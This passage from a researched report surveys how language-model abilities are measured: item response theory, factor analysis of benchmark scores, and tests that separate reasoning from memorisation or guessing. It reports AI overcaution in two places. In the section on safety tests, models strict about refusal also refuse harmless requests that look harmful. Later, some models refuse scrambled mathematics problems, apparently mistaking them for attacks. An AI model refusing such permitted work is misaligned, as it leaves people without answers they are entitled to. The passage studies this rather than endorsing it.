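Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items using answers from 12 models, which gave them only three right-or-wrong answers per parameter. They found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the best models' abilities were well above 3, and concluded that existing benchmarks were too easy for those models. But their formula could also fit an item that strong models missed by giving it a low ceiling instead of a high difficulty, and it is hard to tell which is right from 12 answers per item.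 Zhou and colleagues also report that some benchmarks in their study, including GPQA Diamond, still challenged many models.

Adding more models doesn't help much if they are closely related. Krumdick and colleagues note that one popular leaderboard has results for thousands of models, but most are adapted from a few originals. Models with the same origin tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one.

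### Parameters that don't transfer

Items can behave differently for different groups of test-takers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated GSM8K questions in 11 languages and translated MMLU questions in 7 languages to just over 100 models each, and fitted the formulas separately for each language. The correlation between two languages' estimates averaged about 0.5 for an item's difficulty, 0.35 for how easy it was to guess and 0.1 for its discrimination.

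The result for discrimination is worrying because discrimination determines how much each answer counts. An item with a large weight in English may need a small one in Swahili. The problem also affects shortened tests. When Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the MMLU questions that were most informative under the one-parameter formula, the shorter test ranked models the same way as the full one. With the three-parameter formula, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.76, or 0.69 for models not used in the fitting. On the GSM8K questions, the correlation was at least 0.95 for all the formulas. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave more consistently across languages.

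Item parameters estimated on older models may also not fit newer ones. An item that needs careful arithmetic would have separated models well when they calculated unaided, but it may separate them poorly once they can run code. Evaluators who keep the old parameters will then give the item too much weight, but estimating new ones may shift the scale. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* recommends rating items by the demands they make on a model, partly because adding new models then doesn't change the scores of earlier models.

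### An ability without a name

The formulas use only whether each answer is right or wrong, not the content of the questions. If the items are all syllogisms, evaluators may call $\theta$ "reasoning", but the calculation would be the same for items on any other subject. Takayama and Shimizu say that their "ability" refers to performance in a particular benchmark domain under a particular testing procedure, and that nobody should read it as general intelligence or reasoning competence.

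A good fit doesn't show that $\theta$ measures the intended ability either. If half of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and models differ mainly in how many of the leaked answers they have memorised, those that have memorised the most would get the highest $\theta$. The leaked questions would separate these models from the others very well, so those questions would get the highest discriminations, and an adaptive test would choose them first.

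## How many separate abilities benchmark scores reveal

An estimate like $\theta$ describes each model with a single number, which is misleading unless the models that are best at mathematics are also best at history. Researchers usually check this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many test-takers' scores on different tests.

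### Two mathematics tests and two history tests

The basic formula is

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's scores on all the tests, and $f$ is the list of its values on the factors. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The last term, $e$, covers effects specific to a single test, such as odd wording, an unusual answer format or luck.

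Suppose evaluators give many models two mathematics tests and two history tests. Each test has a loading of 0.9 on the factor for its own subject and zero on the other. If all scores are on a standard scale, two tests of the same subject correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A mathematics test and a history test correlate at 0.81 times $\varphi$, the correlation between the two factors:

| Correlation between factors ($\varphi$) | Same subject | Different subjects | Best description |
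|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.16 | Two nearly separate factors |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.65 | Two overlapping factors |
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | One factor |

All three rows have convergent validity, but discriminant validity fades as $\varphi$ rises and is gone in the last one.

Real scores tend to look like the middle row. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report correlations across 591 models, including these:

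| | GSM8K | Statistics and algebra | European history | US history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Statistics and algebra | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.97 |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1 |

The statistics and algebra test correlates as strongly with European history as with GSM8K, which points towards one factor. But the two history tests agree with each other more closely than one factor would allow. If each test depends only on its own subject's factor, the loadings cancel out and

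$$\varphi=\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times0.78}{0.80\times0.97}}\approx0.83.$$

With a single factor, this would be close to 1. So there are two factors, but they overlap so much that someone who only wants a ranking could reasonably merge them. The second factor may not be knowledge of history, because both history tests ask about long, intricate passages, and Ilić and Gignac classified them as reading comprehension.

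### Components, and how many factors to keep

Many studies of AI use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Kearns points out that this amounts to dropping $e$ from the formula. If some models lose marks on one benchmark because of its unusual answer format, factor analysis can attribute the loss to that benchmark, while principal component analysis has to treat it as part of a capability.

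A large first component is less of a discovery than it sounds. If $p$ tests all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, the first component's share of the total variation is

$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}.$$

For twelve tests that correlate at 0.79, one component explains 81% of the variation. A finding that one component explains 80% of the variation therefore mostly means that the tests correlate highly. Factor analysts often report a share of the common variation instead, which leaves out $e$, so percentages from different studies aren't always comparable.

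In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers let every test load on every factor and estimate all the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they set some loadings to zero beforehand, for example by assuming that history tests don't depend on the mathematics factor, and then check whether the data contradict those assumptions.

Researchers who use exploratory factor analysis also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, then keeps only the factors that explain more variation than those found in the random scores. Researchers find more factors when they use more permissive rules.

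### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an exploratory analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation.

The three-factor solution fit the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Its RMSEA, an error measure that should be at most 0.10, was 0.26. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced much the same three factors.

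The table of results gives another reason to be cautious about the reasoning factor. Two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and the next highest model scored 1.04. Those two models account for nearly four fifths of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor mainly separates them from the other 27. The tasks that loaded most heavily on the factor tested social bias and truthfulness, while two deductive reasoning tasks had fairly low loadings.

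Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing apparent near-copies. To test the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, they assigned twelve tests to four of its abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. This confirmatory analysis failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible.

Neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fitted well. The model that did fit (CFI 0.984, RMSEA 0.089) had a general factor behind all twelve tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. This structure came from looking at the data, so it still needs a test on fresh data, as Cronbach and Meehl would require.

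The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. Models' abilities aren't necessarily more unified than people's, though. Ilić and Gignac note that their battery was narrow, with no spatial tests, and that a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable and raises the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average was only 0.63.

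*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used components for forecasting. It covered 77 models from 21 families (sets of models built in the same way at different sizes), none of which had been trained to follow instructions. The first component of the models' benchmark scores was roughly an overall average and captured nearly 80% of the variation. The top three together captured about 97%.

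Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from the computing power used in training, but they work best within one family, because developers differ in how much they get out of the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues put the components in between. For a model $m$ in family $f$, trained with computation $C_m$, the components are

$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently that family turns computation into capability. An S-shaped curve, the same for all families, then converts $S_m$ into a score on some harder task. The components come straight from benchmark scores, so the method also works for models whose training computation is secret.

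They tested these observational scaling laws by fitting the curves on 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, such as two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words, even when the weaker models were barely above chance. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents from those of weaker models in a separate, instruction-trained set. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, again with good results.

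### Ability or size

Larger models tend to do better at everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose half the models in a sample are small and half are large, and mathematics and history scores are unrelated within each group. If the large models average four within-group standard deviations higher in both subjects, the correlation across the whole sample is 0.80. That correlation wouldn't show that the two subjects draw on a common ability.

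Kearns argues that the general factor found in earlier studies largely reflects model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. When he subtracted the performance that size predicted, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

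His alternative, the structured capabilities model, changes two things. Each factor now has a part that size predicts,

$$f=w\log n+\text{residual},$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters, and the factors affect scores through an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor then breaks up into three sizeable ones. Kearns concludes that it was an illusion created by size, but his own intermediate results point to the curve:

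| Analysis | Shares of common variation, largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Adding model size hardly changed the factors, which still correlated with size. It made two measures of fit, RMSEA and CFI, slightly worse, but improved two others that weigh fit against complexity. Kearns therefore has good evidence that researchers shouldn't assume a linear relationship, but weaker evidence that the general factor is just size.

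He also compared how well the two approaches predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. For the top fifth of models, the average squared error was 1.156 with his factors, 1.473 with principal components and 3.561 with size alone. His factors did better than components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.64$), and one subtask about sequences of events accounts for about 70% of the gap in the averages. Both approaches have a much clearer advantage over size alone, which they couldn't have if they measured nothing but size. Ruan and colleagues likewise found that components predicted the emergent tasks better than model size or training computation.

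Whether to remove the effect of size also depends on the purpose of the analysis. If larger models really are more capable, removing the effect of size removes some of the difference in capability between models. That is reasonable for testing whether mathematics and history are separate abilities, since it shows which models are unusually good at one of them for their size, but it makes no sense for measuring how capable a model is.

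### Current models

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models any more, so researchers use release dates instead. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The sample had 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks, which included GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and four tests of professional or agentic work.

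The first component captured 79.4% of the variation, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu extracted three factors anyway. Release date accounted for about half the differences in models' scores on the dominant factor, and when Zhu subtracted the trend over time, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But with so few models, the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall at all. The four work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

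*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a very similar result for 156 models on ten benchmarks, where one factor accounts for 75% of the variation. The two results are only partly independent, because these scores also come from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI found a median correlation in its own collection of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations between benchmarks across 39 models from 2019 to 2025.

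A sample of models that spans six years is bound to give high correlations between benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, as in the earlier example of small and large models. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with real differences between models released in the same month, and those are the models a buyer usually has to choose between.

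Some of these differences do show up in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that remains after removing the dominant dimension. The next component, "Claudiness", is named after Anthropic's Claude models, many of which are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, according to Ho and colleagues. This pattern looks more like the result of one company's training priorities than an ability many psychologists would have predicted.

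Other researchers find more factors. Zhu cites a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight, using a more permissive rule for counting factors. The count depends on the rule, the tests and the models, so factor analysis can't give a single answer to how many abilities language models have. For capability tests, one dimension accounts for most of the differences among models, and the smaller dimensions vary from study to study.

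### Safety tests don't share one factor

Benchmarks don't always correlate highly with each other. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated models' abilities separately on eight safety benchmarks, then looked for common factors in the estimates for the 134 models with complete data. A single factor accounted for only 47% of the variation and fitted very badly (RMSEA 0.32). Three factors accounted for 77% and fitted well (CFI 0.97).

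The factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that scored higher on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on the refusal tests and zero on the other. Averaging these scores into one "safety" number would hide whether a model refuses too much or too little.

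The names of the factors may be misleading, though. One of the two benchmarks behind "truthfulness" tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The grouping also matches how the benchmarks score answers. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models to score answers, both in the contextual harm group check for particular strings of text, and the two in the truthfulness group use neither method. This may be a coincidence, but the scoring methods could explain some of the separation between the three factors.

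Refusal strictness also isn't a capability, because a strict model may be perfectly able to answer the questions it refuses.

### From a factor to a capability

Standard statistical methods assume that the test-takers are a sample from a larger population, but it is hard to say what that population would be for language models. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. If they hold back models that are very good at one thing and very bad at another, the released ones will look more uniform across abilities than models have to be. The models on the market also change quickly, so a factor found in one year's models may not appear in the next year's.

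Many models are also adapted from the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which is reassuring. But they chose the final 591 by comparing names and parameter counts, so two adaptations of one original could both remain if their names differed enough. Near-copies made a big difference in Zhu's data. Keeping one configuration per model shrank the sample only from 96 to 89 but raised the dominant factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 90.2%.

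Even with a perfect sample, factors would describe how models differ, not how any one of them works. Every test in these studies requires reading English, but reading wouldn't appear as a factor if all the models read English equally well. Conversely, a general factor would appear if more training data improved both algebra and European history, even if a model used separate mechanisms for each. Borsboom and his colleagues made the same point about people when they distinguished the causes of differences between individuals from the processes inside each one.

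Training experiments would give better evidence on this, but most factor studies have only leaderboard scores. Burnell and colleagues did find that instruction-trained models scored higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, but those models also differed in other ways.

### Judging factors by what they predict

Krumdick and colleagues offer a more modest defence of factors, which don't need to be real parts of a model in their view. They argue that estimates of ability should be judged by how efficiently they predict performance on unseen tasks. In their method, every question depends on a general factor and can also depend on several others. This predicted results better than a single ability did.

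The best number of factors for prediction can be larger than the number that parallel analysis keeps. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%, even though parallel analysis had kept only one. This small gain appeared with linear formulas, which predicted best overall, but the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees.

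Predicting scores well doesn't show that a factor measures the ability it's named after, since scores can also correlate because benchmarks share a format or their questions have leaked. The factor can still forecast scores on similar benchmarks, but the forecast may fail on a task with a different format or new material. Someone choosing among the latest models for a specific job, such as reading scanned invoices, will learn more from the small differences that the general factor leaves out than from the factor itself.

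## Telling reasoning from recall and guesswork

A model can answer a hard question correctly without the reasoning that the question's writer had in mind. It may have seen the question in training, for example, or picked the only option that sounded plausible. Accuracy, estimated ability and factors all count such an answer like any other, so evaluators need further tests to find out how a model got its marks. Different tests catch different shortcuts:

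| How the model got the right answer | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It had memorised the item | Fresh items of the same kind and difficulty | Lower accuracy on the fresh items |
| It recalled a fact that gives the answer away | Tasks in an invented system, with all the rules in the question | Failure when there is nothing to recall |
| It eliminated the other options | The options without the question, or the question without the options | Accuracy above chance without the question, or much lower accuracy without the options |
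| It guessed, or used an unproved rule of thumb | Marking the working as well as the answer | Right answers without a valid argument |
| It found the answer online during the test | The same test without web access, and a check of the search log | Lower accuracy offline, or a visit to a page with the answer |

Contamination is exposure to test items or their answers, in training or during the test, so it includes both memorised items and answers found online. A model that scores lower without internet access may have copied answers when it was online, or it may have looked up a formula and done the rest itself. The search log can help to distinguish the two.

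### Small changes to a school problem

Perturbation tests change an item and compare a model's accuracy before and after. Take the GSM8K problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May:

| Change | New detail | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72 |
| Name | Omar sells the clips | 72 |
| Numbers | 62 friends in April | 93 |
| Irrelevant clause | Six of the clips sold in May were slightly bent | 72 |
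| Extra step | Twice as many clips in June as in May | 120 |

A model that had only memorised the answer "72" would fail if the numbers in the question changed, but could still pass if only the name changed. Changing the numbers also requires a new answer key, as *GSM-SEM* (2026) notes, so researchers usually write a question template with a formula that calculates the answer.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. The paper tested 25 models, most of them small. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they averaged on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding an irrelevant clause cut it by up to 65%. The paper hypothesised that the language models of the time couldn't do genuine logical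 reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

For GSM1k, also from 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K rather than using templates. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on these than on GSM8K. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorised them. The leading models scored about the same on both sets.

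GSM-Symbolic provides good evidence that some models' GSM8K scores were too high. It provides much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, for several reasons:

- GPT-4o's accuracy hardly fell when the names and numbers changed, so the problem wasn't common to all language models even then.
- Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that one model's accuracy varied by more than 12 points across the 50 versions of the test, and another's by about 15. But each version had only 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance on every question, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart.
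- They also found that accuracy fell as problems got longer. Random slips would produce the same pattern, because a longer problem gives a model more chances to make one.
- An irrelevant clause changes what the problem tests. In school problems nearly every number matters, so a model that subtracts the six bent clips may have reasoned from a wrong assumption about the question. That is a real weakness, since tax returns are full of irrelevant numbers, but it isn't the same as copying remembered steps.

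Later models are much more robust. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems and reports that distracting context caused only one model, the small GPT-4o-mini, to collapse. The stronger models were also largely robust to new formats and paraphrases.

Harsher changes still lower some models' scores. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while models with open weights, which anyone can download, lost far more. All the models handled substituted words fairly well, but the open-weight models did badly when the text was scrambled or encoded visually, and some scored 0% on such tasks. A score of zero may only mean that the model couldn't read the problem. Some models refused to answer, apparently because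 they mistook the strange text for an attack.

### New numbers for a competition problem

GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much about memorisation. If a model solves 95% of new problems, memorising every original could raise its score on the originals by at most five points. Harder problems leave room for a larger gap between the two scores, but writing new versions of them by hand takes a lot of expert time.

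Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, automated the work by having a language model turn each problem into a template, a program that picks new values, and a program that computes the answer. The answer program has to reproduce the known answer from the original values. Experts solved 220 of the resulting competition problems and accepted all of them, although 11 were restatements of the originals.

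One of the original problems comes from AIME 2024. In a triangle $ABC$, $I$ is the centre of the circle that touches all three sides from the inside, with radius $r=6$. $O$ is the centre of the circle through the three corners, with radius $R=13$. The lines $IA$ and $OI$ are perpendicular. What is $AB\times AC$?

1. A theorem of Euler's says that $OI^2=R(R-2r)$ in any triangle.
2. The triangle $AIO$ has a right angle at $I$, and its longest side $OA$ is $R$. By Pythagoras, $IA^2=R^2-OI^2=2Rr$.
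3. In any triangle, $AB\times AC=IA^2+4Rr$.
4. Here that comes to $6Rr=6\times13\times6=468$.

Changing the values to $R=14$ and $r=5$ changes the answer from 468 to 420. A model that had only memorised 468 would fail this version. But a model that had memorised the formula $6Rr$ from a published solution would only need to multiply, so a right answer doesn't show that it derived the formula.

Evaluators can detect when a model is using a remembered formula by changing the structure of the problem. If the angle at $I$ is 60° instead of 90°, with $R=15$ and $r=5$, step 2 needs the law of cosines, which gives $IA^2=300$. The answer is then $300+4\times15\times5=600$, whereas the remembered formula gives 450. However, this version is also harder for a solver who has never seen the original, so a lower score could reflect either memorisation or difficulty.

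### Separating memory from difficulty

To tell these apart, Cheng and colleagues changed only the values, names and wording, and applied the same procedure to benchmarks that models were more or less likely to have seen. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, five attempts at every problem:

| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
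| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Beyond-AIME is the important comparison because its problems are at least as hard as AIME's but less widely used, so models are less likely to have memorised them. If rewriting made problems harder, accuracy on Beyond-AIME should have fallen clearly too, but it fell by only one point. Subtracting that point from the fall on AIME 2024 leaves about 13 points, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to familiarity. Accuracy on AIME 2025, which had been in circulation for less time, fell half as much as on AIME 2024, although the edits to the two years' problems were about equally large. The pattern was similar when two other language models wrote the new versions.

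A fall of 14 points could mean a great deal of memorisation. Suppose the new versions are exactly as hard as the originals, and models always get memorised problems right. The memorised share would then be

$$\frac{84.46-70.25}{100-70.25}\approx48\%.$$

Yet the models solved 70% of the new versions, which they couldn't have done by repeating stored answers. A model can memorise heavily and still have real problem-solving ability.

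Familiarity may not explain the whole fall. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 14 points is about four problems, and the difference between the two years is about two. Cheng and colleagues' margins of error reflect differences between models, not the small number of problems. A few rewritten problems that happened to be harder could therefore change these figures a lot.

Their own examples show how this can happen. In one, each corner of an octagon is coloured green or purple at random, and the solver has to find the probability that some rotation moves every purple corner to a place that was green. Gemini 3 Pro solved it. When the shape had 12 corners, the model handled cases with up to four purple corners correctly but went wrong at five. The octagon's solution only covers cases up to four, so the model may have been following a familiar solution too closely. But the 12-corner version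 also takes more work, because its solution has to cover cases up to six.

Rewriting a test can also accidentally make it easier. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the original GSM8K questions but only 10 of the rewritten ones, probably because the rewriting removed some ambiguous questions and wrong answers. Such repairs raise accuracy and could hide a small effect of memorisation. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy barely changed, from 79.3% on the originals to 79.4% on 871 variants. Cheng and colleagues don't use this result to judge whether models were familiar with the questions, because the answers were checked by language models rather than programs.

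They suggest that a better test would be to rewrite both an older set of problems and a set published after every model's training ended. If familiarity with the original problems causes the drop in scores, the drop should appear only on the older set.

### Answering without the question

On a multiple-choice benchmark, evaluators can hide the question and show the model only the options. If the model still does better than chance, the options contain clues to the correct answer.

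Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options alone, as they did with SuperGPQA. It chose the right answer on 39% of MMLU questions, where chance is 25%, and 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, where chance is 10%. These figures measure how much information the options contain, but a model may not use all of it. Without this training, the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) ran the test on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only "minor" matches the wording of the Civil Code, so someone who knows the code might pick the right option without seeing the question.

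Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was shown only the answer options, in eight random orders per question, and was right 38% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, when guessing would produce less than one. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times, along with a few that had too many unreadable responses. When models were given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Like the adversarial filtering for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), this filter removed questions that one model could answer but left many that stronger models could.

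A model can also score above chance by favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, answered A 92% of the time. It scored 29% without seeing the question, because A happened to be correct for 29% of the questions.

Ovcharov removed this effect by placing the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct option at A is simply how often it picks A, and likewise for B, C and D. The four accuracies must then add up to 1. On a sample of 400 questions, they came to:

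| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50% |

The score of Amazon's Nova Pro isn't clearly different from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is strongly biased toward the last option. Its accuracy is 65% when the correct option is last and 12% when it is first, but its overall score shows that it also uses the options' content.

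The questions have been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorised them. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. An examiner made up the wrong options, so a model can't work out their exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests they had seen some of the questions before. But neither model was more likely to answer these questions correctly from the options alone, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain their success.

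Answering from the options alone can involve reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three benchmarks without the questions, and read some of the reasoning the models wrote before choosing. The models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements (such as that spiders eat grass), looked for patterns, and tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% when it didn't.

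Some strategies were shallow. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle. Question writers can use such cases to fix their options. The model's written reasoning may not reveal how it chose, but the reasoning passed several checks, such as whether another model could predict the answer from it.

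A model may therefore work out an answer from the law even when the options alone would have been enough. GPT-5.6 scored 96% on a sample of the same Ukrainian questions when it saw them in full, and it may have solved many of them properly. An options-only score of 50% still weakens the claim that those marks show an ability to apply the law to a question, because the model could also have earned many of them by recognising genuine legal wording. The problem depends on the format of the options. In LEXam, another law benchmark, the options are combinations such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, and models score no better than chance when they can't see the question.

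### Marking the argument as well as the answer

A more direct way to detect lucky answers is to read the model's working. For GPQA Diamond, *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) instructs a language model to mark the answer and the reasoning separately. If the model being tested reaches the right option by dismissing the others without good reason, it gets credit for the answer but not full credit for the reasoning.

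Yeadon and colleagues did this much more thoroughly for physics questions from HLE. They excluded questions that had images, were multiple-choice, or only tested recall, which left 99. They then set some aside for a pilot study and dropped others that had no single defensible answer, leaving 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question in numbered steps, 237 solutions in total.

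Each solution got two labels, one for whether the final answer was correct and one for the first false step, if there was one. Abandoning an approach didn't count as an error, but making a false claim while trying it did. Leaving out a proof counted only if something false followed. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all the solutions, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after further exchanges. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without seeing each label's source.

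The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of the solutions that both had labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time. GPT-5.5 also helped to label its own solutions, which isn't ideal. The results were:

| Final answer | Working | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No error found | 130 |
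| Correct | At least one error | 24 |
| Wrong | | 83 |

About 16% of the 154 correct answers came with an error, but most of the errors didn't matter much. In eight cases, the model corrected itself or made the mistake in an approach it later abandoned. Seven errors were in side remarks, and another seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result.

Only two correct answers, or about 1%, had no valid argument behind them. One question required counting how many of certain values lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that two of the values were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

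On these questions, marking only the final answer barely overstates how often models can produce a sound argument, so their scores are harder to dismiss as luck. But Yeadon and colleagues removed the questions that were easiest to guess or answer from memory, so the share of right answers without a sound argument could be much higher on HLE as a whole.

A sound written argument also doesn't rule out recall. HLE's questions are public, so a model could remember an answer and write a derivation that leads to it, or remember the derivation too. If the model also writes a sound solution after an evaluator changes the problem's numbers and structure, memorisation becomes a much less plausible explanation.

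### Rules for languages that don't exist

Recalled facts are hard to detect because most questions require some knowledge. One solution is to invent the subject matter. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which says that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described the rules of fictional languages to models without giving examples of output, and designed the rules so that following them would produce text that is very unlikely given those patterns.

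They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without its thinking mode, collecting 50 outputs from each for every set of rules. There were three kinds of task:

- **Stories.** Some prompts listed rare letter pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. Others described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's median output, these pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first case and 57% in the second. Merely seeing the pairs in the prompt can't explain that difference.
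- **Double verbs.** Models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs.
- **Translation.** Models had to translate between two invented languages with 15 or more rules. In one language, for example, "-qw" marks the past tense, while in the other it marks the future. Qwen in thinking mode sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

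To check for contamination, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training datasets for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. The search can't rule out exposure for models whose training data are secret, but it makes recall an unlikely explanation.

The results are good evidence against the strong parrot view, since a model that relied only on familiar word patterns would be unlikely to produce such strange text. Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the results show reasoning. A model can use the meaning of an instruction without being able to plan or draw inferences from it.

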